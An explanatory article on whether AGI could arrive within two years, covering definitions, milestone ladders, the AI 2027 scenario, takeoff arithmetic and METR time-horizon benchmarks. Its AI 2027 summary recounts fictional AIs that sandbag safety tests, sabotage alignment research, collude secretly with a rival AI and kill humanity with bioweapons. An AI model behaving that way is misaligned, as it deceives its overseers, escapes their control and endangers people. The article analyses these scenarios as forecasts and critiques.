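# Could AGI arrive within two years? The evidence, and how to read scenarios such as AI 2027

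## What "AGI", "a country of geniuses" and "within two years" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human experts at nearly all mental work. No system yet meets the stricter definitions, but some AI company leaders and forecasters think one could exist by the end of 2028. The best-known detailed account of how that might happen is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small research group, the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research, and progress then speeds up sharply.

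People use "AGI" to mean very different things. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, traces one definition to 1997: systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and could be used in almost any industrial or military operation. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In 2023, Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from a system that equals an unskilled person to one that outperforms every skilled person. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the abilities of a well-educated adult, which are well below those of a top expert. The forecasting site Metaculus includes robotics in its definition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by 80,000 Hours, criticises that definition as too strict, because robots lag behind, and also too loose, because it leaves out long projects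 and new scientific insight.

Around New Year 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, partly because the model could not run a vending machine at a profit. In surveys, too, descriptions that sound nearly alike can produce forecasts decades apart. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every possible task and 2116 for machines that could take over every occupation.

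### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a fuller description in October 2024 under the name "powerful AI", and summed it up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats the description in full. The description has six parts, some much easier to test than others.

- The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, among them biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. Outsiders can check a proof of an unsolved theorem or run a large program that the system wrote from scratch. An "extremely good" novel, which is another of Amodei's examples, needs judges, and judges differ.
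- It has every tool that a person working remotely has: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. Anyone can see whether a product has these. Amodei also asks that it use them with more skill than the most capable humans, and that would take a great many head-to-head comparisons to establish.
- It works alone on tasks of hours, days or weeks and asks for clarification when it needs to, as a good employee would. Evaluators can measure this as a time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. Amodei names no success rate, and a system that finishes half of its week-long tasks is a long way from one that finishes nearly all of them.
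- It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A demonstration would settle this. Household robots can therefore remain clumsy without disqualifying it.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. This is mostly arithmetic for the company that owns the chips, and a matter of estimation for everyone else.
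- The copies can work on separate tasks or together, as human colleagues do. Evaluators could give a team of copies a large project, though the definition states no passing mark.

To convey the scale, Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner.

Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* turns this description into testable claims. Under its definition, powerful AI could do AI research without human help at least about as fast as human staff would. It could also do virtually all the remote research work of any single company or laboratory in most scientific fields. Finally, it could do the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter or more of such work in the United States. Employees of an AI company could fairly easily tell whether AI research could run without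 them. Science and office work would take longer to judge, and the public might have to wait even longer if the company didn't release its strongest system.

### A ladder of milestones

The AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the word AGI in its forecasts and instead uses a series of narrower milestones. The plain definitions of the first two milestones below come from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) and from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The exact definitions come from the group's 2025 model, which assumes each system is dropped into the world as it was then.

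| Milestone | Plain meaning | Exact version |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | A leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Alone, on 5% of the company's computing power, it gets as much coding done as the whole human staff would without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI | It is also an AC, and on 1% of the computing power it chooses and interprets experiments as well as a staff made up entirely of people as good as the company's best |
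| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best humans at virtually all mental tasks | In 95% of those jobs, it stands twice as far above the best human as the best human stands above the median professional |

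When the group's charts show a date for "AGI", they mean TED-AI.

No company is going to dismiss its engineers to test whether it has reached AC, so forecasters have to infer it, chiefly from uplift, which is how many times more work a person gets done with AI than without. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, guessed that AC corresponds to a coding uplift of about 20 times. The definitions have also changed slightly. A SAR once had to match 30 times as many of a company's best researchers, each working 30 times faster. Now it only has to match the researchers themselves, so old and new SAR forecasts are not quite about the same thing.

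Both AC and SAR compare a company without its people to a company without its AI. Cotra, quoted in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), uses "parity" for the point at which losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing the people, and "supremacy" for a later point at which output would rise if the people left. Between parity and supremacy, human researchers still contribute, so a company that had passed AC or even SAR could have good reason to keep them.

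### One forecast, two answers

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists and skilled forecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on commercial sale that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, meaning one better than nine in ten of their peers. It must do so in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecasts the year in which more than half of its members will agree that such a system exists.

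This requires less skill than TED-AI, since the 90th percentile is below the top of a profession. But unlike TED-AI, it also requires that the system be on sale and affordable, and that a majority of the panel have noticed it.

Suppose that Ana and Ben expect exactly the same events. In October 2028, a company finishes a system that equals top experts at virtually all mental tasks. At first it costs eight times as much to run as a human expert, and the company uses it only internally. In the summer of 2029, the cost falls to three times a human expert's and the company starts selling the system. If asked whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, Ana would say yes because she has TED-AI in mind, and Ben would say no because he has the panel's definition in mind. New evidence about AI couldn't settle their disagreement, which is only about what "AGI" means. Under Metaculus's definition, which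 also requires robotics, AGI might arrive later still.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion", because a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. Lermen's *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* points out that in the original, narrow sense of the term, a single AI rewrites the algorithm it is running on. Most people now use the term to mean that AI systems write the code, choose the experiments and train the next model inside an AI company.

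A program that edits itself might improve within minutes, but a company whose researchers are AI systems would take longer because it still has to run experiments and train the new model on chips. When the AI Futures Project added this training step to its forecasting model in August 2026, very fast outcomes became less likely.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, separates a "maximalist" version of this loop, in which an AI system designs its own successor unaided, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes the laboratories more productive and the gains compound. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the loop had already started at Anthropic, which is a claim about the prosaic version. Both versions matter to forecasters because either could break the trends they extrapolate. Researchers at METR (2026) say they study the subject because AI capabilities have grown rapidly for five years and they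 want to know whether to expect an acceleration.

Takeoff is the passage from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts about a year or less, which usually requires each doubling of AI's abilities to take less time than the one before. The first might take a year, for example, the second eight months and the third five. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, and the extra AI labour does not make up for it, the doublings take longer and the process needs more chips to keep going. Some writers measure takeoff by economic growth rather than by AI's abilities. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Economic growth during a slow takeoff, by this definition, can still be far faster than any in history.

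### Three dates

"When will AGI arrive?" can refer to at least three different moments. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six, ending with human extinction, but most arguments about 2028 are about these three.

One possible arrival date is when a capable enough system first exists inside a company, which outsiders learn about only later. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic was using its Claude Mythos Preview model internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the model's public date of 7 April. A system that a company judged too dangerous or too valuable to release could remain unknown to outsiders for much longer.

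Another is the date when AI research runs mainly without people. This could well come before AGI, since a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) needs to excel only at AI research. Redwood Research worked out what would have to happen in the months before powerful AI if Anthropic's forecast were right. In its timeline, AI research is fully automated one month before powerful AI exists.

The last is the date when the wider world changes, though people rarely say how much change they mean. Cunningham collects thresholds that economists have proposed. William Nordhaus's is economic growth above 20% a year, and Tom Davidson's is growth of world output above 30% a year. Amodei acknowledges in his definition that powerful AI may have to wait for the physical world and for other people's software. Such a system could exist in a data centre in December 2028 while hospitals, factories and most offices carried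 on much as before.

The deadline implied by "within two years" depends on when the forecast was made. Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that Amodei thought powerful AI might be one to two years away, which means by January 2028. Two years from December 2026 would be the end of December 2028. Some forecasts are also conditional. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slowed down and the date passed without AGI, the forecast would not have been wrong.

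### Median and mode

A careful forecaster does not name one year. They spread 100% of probability over all the possible dates, and the result is a probability distribution. Here is an invented one, for a forecast made in December 2026:

| AGI first exists in | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 12% | 47% |
| 2030 | 8% | 55% |
| 2031–2035 | 20% (4% a year) | 75% |
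| 2036–2050 | 15% (1% a year) | 90% |
| Later or never | 10% | 100% |

The mode, the most likely year, is 2027. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls in 2030, when the cumulative probability passes 50%. The forecast is right-skewed because AGI cannot arrive earlier than now but could arrive much later, and this long tail makes the median later than the mode. The forecaster can truthfully say that 2027 is the most likely year, that there is an 80% chance AGI will not arrive in 2027, and that the chance of AGI within two years is 35%.

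Real forecasts can be even more lopsided. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave full automation of coding a 10% chance of happening by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% only by 2085.

The confusion also affected *AI 2027*. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the writing began. By publication that median had slipped to 2028, but 2027 was still Kokotajlo's mode. The team kept 2027, partly because it would have been annoying to change, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Months later, several newspapers reported a large retreat after comparing the old mode with the output of a new model. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares the medians instead. Kokotajlo's had moved from 2028 to December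 2030, a real delay of two to three years, but part of the reported shift came from comparing two different statistics.

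## What the AI 2027 scenario says and how it was made

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, from mid-2025 to the end of the decade. Kokotajlo and colleagues invented the company to avoid singling out a real one, and put its rivals three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on building AI that is good at AI research, so that each model can help make the next, and most of the plot results from that choice.

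AI 2027 expresses this help as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much research progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Both periods include time spent waiting for experiments to finish. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, which AI 2027 takes to be about half of AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which keeps growing at its usual speed, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall AI progress only about fivefold.

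### The story up to September 2027

In the scenario, AI agents in mid-2025 can order a meal or add up a budget, but they bungle enough tasks that few people rely on them. By early 2026, Agent-1 is making OpenBrain's research go 50% faster, though it still resembles "a scatterbrained employee who thrives under careful management". By the end of that year, the job market for junior programmers is in turmoil and the stock market has risen 30%. After that, milestones come every month or two.

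| Date in the story | Leading system | Multiplier | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | Handles well-specified coding, needs close management |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Nearly equals top experts at running experiments, but is a below-average judge of which to run |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | Superhuman coder |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, after more training | 10 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers can no longer contribute |
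| August 2027 | OpenBrain's best models | 25 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | A single copy is better at AI research than any human |

Agent-3 depends on two breakthroughs. The first lets the model pass long lists of numbers from each step of its reasoning to the next, where earlier models had to write their thoughts in words. This carries perhaps a thousand times more information, but people can no longer read it. The second is a training loop in which engineers let a model think for a long time, or in teams, and then train a new model to reach the same answers quickly. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only four times faster, because the company has to wait for experiments and needs people to decide which ones are worth running. In July, OpenBrain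 announces that it has achieved AGI and sells a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public.

In the scenario, China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power in mid-2026. Its government nationalises AI research around one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. *AI 2027* includes a plan for the theft, in which the spies use an insider's credentials to access 25 servers and each server sends out 4% of the model. The whole operation takes less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little damage. By August DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain. The theft is necessary to the plot because a long lead would give OpenBrain time to stop and investigate when something went wrong.

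In September, OpenBrain's Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those OpenBrain tried to give it. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a few easily checked subjects, could not distinguish honest answers from answers that merely looked honest. Agent-4 sabotages OpenBrain's safety research so that it can make its successor loyal to itself. The older Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some safety tasks, as if the unaltered model had been trying to fail. When the human safety researchers learn of this and other warning signs, they circulate a memo. AI 2027 adds in a footnote that in reality such scheming might very plausibly go unnoticed.

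### One vote, two endings

A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times in October 2027. The government and OpenBrain set up a joint Oversight Committee. With DeepCent two months behind, the committee has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. The story then splits into two versions, with the committee voting 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in one and 6–4 against in the other.

In the race ending, the committee carries on. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs go away, and in November Agent-4 produces Agent-5, which is loyal to Agent-4. Agent-5 reaches superintelligence by the end of the year and becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have regained control. Through 2028 American and Chinese AI systems persuade their governments to build robot factories, which make a million robots a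 month by the end of the year. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their rival systems with a shared one, Consensus-1, but the deal is really between two misaligned AIs. Consensus-1 waits until it no longer needs people and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in mid-2030.

In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts the channel through which copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, and OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside safety researchers. They question the isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in plain English but speeds up AI research much less, with a multiplier of 20 compared with the 70 Agent-4 had reached. To stay ahead of China, the President merges the leading American AI projects into OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Safer-2, which arrives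 in January 2028, is aligned and its reasoning is readable. By April, Safer-4 is superintelligent. It too makes a secret bargain with its misaligned Chinese counterpart, but it reports the bargain truthfully to the White House. By 2030 poverty is disappearing and people are settling the solar system, but it is unclear whether the handful of people on the Oversight Committee have given up their control of the AI.

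Even in the hopeful version, superintelligence arrives only about four months later than in the race version. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* states that neither ending is a recommendation and that the slowdown ending makes optimistic technical assumptions. Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried for a while to write a good ending in which solving alignment took longer than two or three months, but gave up because they couldn't find a realistic way for governments to hold the race back for that long.

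### How the authors wrote it

Lifland produced a first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication. The authors wrote the period up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and continued until they reached an ending. They discarded the story and started again many times. They wrote the race ending first, without having chosen it in advance. Kokotajlo and colleagues also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote the drafts to make them more readable.

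Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. It says its forecasts are substantially more uncertain from January 2027, when AI in the scenario is speeding up its own development and the old trends no longer apply. It describes the pace of the 2027 chapters as roughly a median guess, and says the actual pace could plausibly be about five times slower or faster.

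Lifland told AXRP that a scenario built by choosing the most likely event at every step will leave out extraordinary events, even when at least one is likely to happen. If each month has a 3% chance of such an event, the chance of at least one over the 30 months from April 2025 to October 2027 is about 60%. The authors therefore included some individually unlikely events, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more. On the main questions, such as the pace of progress, misalignment and government involvement, they wrote what they thought most likely. Many of the details were unlikely. For example, Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI develops.

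Five supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Dean's computing forecast came early and went more or less directly into the story, and a list of hypotheses about what AI might want became the goals supplement. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting. Lifland said that the takeoff forecast affected the spacing of the milestones, but that otherwise the two forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning. They are weak independent evidence for the story's dates, because the team already had those dates when it built the models.

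The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, shows how extrapolating a trend could give a superhuman coder in March 2027. METR had found that the length of coding tasks AI could complete doubled every seven months over 2019–2025, and every four months from 2024. *Timelines Forecast* starts from 30-minute tasks and assumes that a superhuman coder must complete tasks a little over a year long with 80% success. If a working year is 2,000 hours, that requires about 12 doublings. At a steady four months each, they would take four years and end in 2029. The forecast instead assumes that each doubling takes 15% less time than the last, so 12 doublings take about 23 months, from spring 2025 to early 2027. It also assumes no war, no major disruption to supply chains and no deliberate slowdown.

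### From superhuman coder to superintelligence in a year

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) estimates how long it would take to get from AI that can do all the coding to superintelligence. It first estimates how many years each step would take if people did all the remaining research themselves with a fixed supply of chips, and then how much AI would speed it up. The starting point is the superhuman coder, an older and more demanding version of the Automated Coder. It requires 30 times as many copies as the company has researchers, each finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best human coder.

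| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier | Human-only research needed to reach the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years | About 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years | About 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (vastly better than the best human) | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years | About 2 months |
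| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – | – |

In the first step, four years of human research would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5, and about two months at a constant 25. The multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step, so the time falls in between, at a little under five months. The simulation gives about four because it also includes a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Over all three steps, AI does about 118 years of human research. The typical times in the last column add up to less than a year, but each step is far more likely to overrun badly than to finish very early, so the median for all three steps together is about 13 months. That puts superintelligence in April 2028, four months later than in the scenario.

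A superhuman coder would make coding perhaps 100 times faster, but coding is only part of research. To estimate the overall multiplier, Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore list ways such fast coding could save time elsewhere. The company could give all its chips to one team at a time (1.5 to 3 times faster), run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they waste a run (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). Kokotajlo and Lifland lower the estimate slightly because identical copies of the coder share blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

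For the superhuman researcher, the same kind of list gave 417. The authors thought this was too high and relied on two other methods. The first started with researchers who work 30 times faster but have no more chips, so that each has a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of thought. The authors cut the 30 to about 7, based on small, informal polls about how much less people would achieve with fewer chips. Adjustments for more workers, better workers and less variety then raised it to 26. The second method used a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies and gave 24. The authors settled on 25. The agreement between the two methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because both include the same factor of 2.5 for raising everyone to the level of the best researcher, which comes from a survey of eight people whom the authors describe as friends.

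The 19 years in the second row are even more sensitive to guesswork. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that it takes ten years of research effort, counted at the 2025 rate, to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and five more to match its best. That second step raises total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so total effort has to grow by half two more times, from 15 years to about 34, a difference of 19. If going from median to best took ten years of effort instead of five, the same formula would give 60 years instead of 19. With the multipliers unchanged, that step would last about eleven months instead of four.

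The arithmetic is sound, but small changes to the inputs can add most of a year. The authors' own ranges are much wider, with an 80% interval for superintelligence that runs from June 2027 to after 2100. In December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The forecast is best read as showing that a one-year takeoff follows from assumptions that some informed people find reasonable.

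### What the authors claimed, and the 2021 precedent

In April 2025 the authors called it "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade, but they did not predict that it would arrive in 2027. Each author's most likely year for the arrival of a superhuman coder was 2027 or 2028, and their medians ranged from 2028 to 2030. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", faster than about four-fifths of the futures the team could imagine. In November 2025 the group added a note to the website to correct readers who had taken the title for a firm date. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its original model with one whose estimate for full coding automation was about three to five years later.

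AI 2027 drew part of its authority from an earlier scenario. In August 2021, before he worked at OpenAI, Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story that stopped short of AGI. More than a year before ChatGPT, it included AI that reasons step by step in writing, training runs costing $100 million and American restrictions on chip exports, though it dated the restrictions to mid-2024 and they came in 2022. It also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that, according to Alexander in 2025, had not happened. Alexander still thought the piece could pass for a garbled but basically reasonable history of the years that followed. That is a good reason to take Kokotajlo seriously about the near future, but it doesn't test his judgment about an intelligence explosion, because the 2021 piece doesn't include one.

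### Objections to the story

Alexander, in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, writes that sceptics expect shortages of inputs such as chips to slow AI itself, and factories and regulations to slow its effects on the economy. *AI 2027* disputes the first point because cleverer researchers would get more out of the same chips. Steve Newman, in *When Decades Become Days*, praised the scenario for its unusual detail but wished that it had listed the activities that make up AI research and the abilities AI would need for them. Without such a list, it is hard to judge the larger speed-ups. Newman agreed that AI tools will speed up research and called a 2,500-fold speed-up "colossal".

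The best-known objection to the ending is that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they were, although medicine in the same story has cured cancer and even ageing by 2029. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raised it in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects superhuman AI to arrive later, but accepted the scenario's timeline for the sake of argument. If the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories, he argued, the second-strongest can surely install air filters and virus sensors in buildings.

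He estimated that cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by 1.5. Together these would give a factor of 18, which he thought was enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading. In computer security, he expects defenders to gain the advantage once programmers can run a superintelligent bug-finder on their code before releasing it. To counter manipulation, he proposed giving people, or at least the officials who make decisions, an AI that is loyal to them and checks what they are told. He thinks imperfect defences could be enough, because a high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position. He concluded that helping one well-meaning company win the race could make the world less safe, because it would remove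 those who might resist if the company's AI went wrong.

Kokotajlo replied under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025). He mainly argued that Buterin's defenders need a trustworthy AI at least nearly as strong as the attacker, and that nobody has one in the race ending. The second-strongest system, which is Chinese, is also misaligned, and anyone who tried to build a loyal AI in 2028 would face sabotage from systems that already advise the government. He conceded that reality would probably be messier than a single clean strike, and said that the authors had been under pressure to keep the story short. He also agreed that building up one dominant AI is dangerous. Finally, he challenged Buterin to write his own dated scenario showing who builds the defences and when.

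Another commenter, Tom Davidson, doubted that the AI could quietly neglect defensive research. He argued that OpenBrain's staff could ask human experts for their 50 best ideas and compare them with the AI's own list, and that a glaring omission would look suspicious. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders can already name reforms that OpenAI should make but hasn't, and that this has never produced a consensus that the company is acting in bad faith. Lukas Finnveden pointed out that employees who all suspected the AI would have far more influence over it than a few charities have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted the point, but said he had been imagining leaders who trusted the AI.

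Buterin's criticism seriously weakens the last chapter, because a plague that kills almost everyone before any sensor detects it is hard to reconcile with the medicine of 2029. The criticism matters much less for the rest of the race ending, where people have lost control by the end of 2027 and the weapons are used more than two years later. The disagreement is about whether some capable AI would still side with humans at that point, which depends on how many companies are close to the leader and how well they have aligned their systems.

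An alternative scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), changes the first of these. It assumes that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so OpenBrain enters 2027 with two American rivals only one month behind. It also drops the assumption that Agent-4 lets itself be shut down quietly. Both changes make the slowdown ending harder to reach. In the original, retraining a safer model takes OpenBrain all of October 2027. With rivals that close, it would have lost its lead among American companies in that time, regardless of China's progress.

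## What tests of current models show

The timelines supplement to *AI 2027* estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon, and METR's chart has since become the best-known picture of AI progress. In 2026 METR was running out of tasks that the strongest models fail, which made the chart less useful for comparing them. Other tests still distinguish between them, but the results depend heavily on the kind of work, and systems that settle famous mathematical problems also produce research reports that an employer would send back.

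### How METR measures a time horizon

To measure how long a task is, METR first pays specialists in software, machine learning and computer security to do it as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The specialists have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable human times, it uses estimates.

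The AI model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls from near 100% for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The chance of success on a task of length t is 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply the curve falls.

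Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts the model's 80% horizon at only about one hour. Those two figures give a b of about 0.56. With that value, the curve predicts that the model would succeed at about a third of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week.

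The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often mistaken for how long an AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. Success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, and an engineer who already knew the code would often need less time.

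METR's earlier figure of a doubling every seven months comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which covered 12 models and 170 tasks. When METR (2026) switched to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. The choice of rate greatly affects a forecast, because the horizon grows about threefold in a year if it doubles every seven months and about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days.

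### Why the measurement is failing at the top

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, explains that the set contains few very long tasks, and that METR has more often had to guess how long those take people. METR (2026) reported in February that even the enlarged set was nearly saturated, with the best models close to the highest possible scores.

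In May, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Others estimated the time horizon by converting the model's scores on other benchmarks into hours. Todd got about 40 hours, though he noted that METR's longest task takes 30. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours. These are extrapolations, and a forecaster who starts from 87 hours instead of 16 adds more than two doublings to the time horizon without any new evidence.

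METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that it estimates would take people far longer. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding.

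In one of the new tasks, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Yet Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful. Either way, models have improved at this work but are still not clearly good at it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

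Adding longer tasks alone won't solve the problem. To time a month-long task properly, METR would have to pay several experts for a month each, and some of them would fail. If the task were also open-ended, experts would have to read and grade every attempt.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside re-analysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled testers tended to get the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

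*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses 228 tasks and 26 models to examine how much harder tasks become for AI as they take humans longer. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans about two minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. So a steady doubling time on METR's chart doesn't mean that each doubling is equally hard.

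The writer Ramez Naam is a more hostile critic. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations for the same models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest model available on 1 September, the extrapolation gives 26.7 hours, which Naam compares with company figures that work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google.

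The comparison with the strongest model is less fair, because another company may have built that model. Naam also discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. This matters a great deal for the 80% horizon. If a quarter of the requests were impossible, even a perfect worker would succeed at only 75% and would have no 80% horizon. Still, it would take many impossible requests to explain a gap this large. Naam's figures are good evidence against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a manager can hand over to a model.

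### The capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI works around the shortage of long tasks by combining many benchmarks (37, by Todd's count) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch fits a single statistical model to all the results, finding the values that best reproduce the known scores. These values are each AI model's ability, each benchmark's difficulty, and how sharply scores on each benchmark rise with ability.

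If two AI models have been tested on different benchmarks, Epoch can still compare them through other models tested on both. When a benchmark becomes too easy, harder ones extend the scale.

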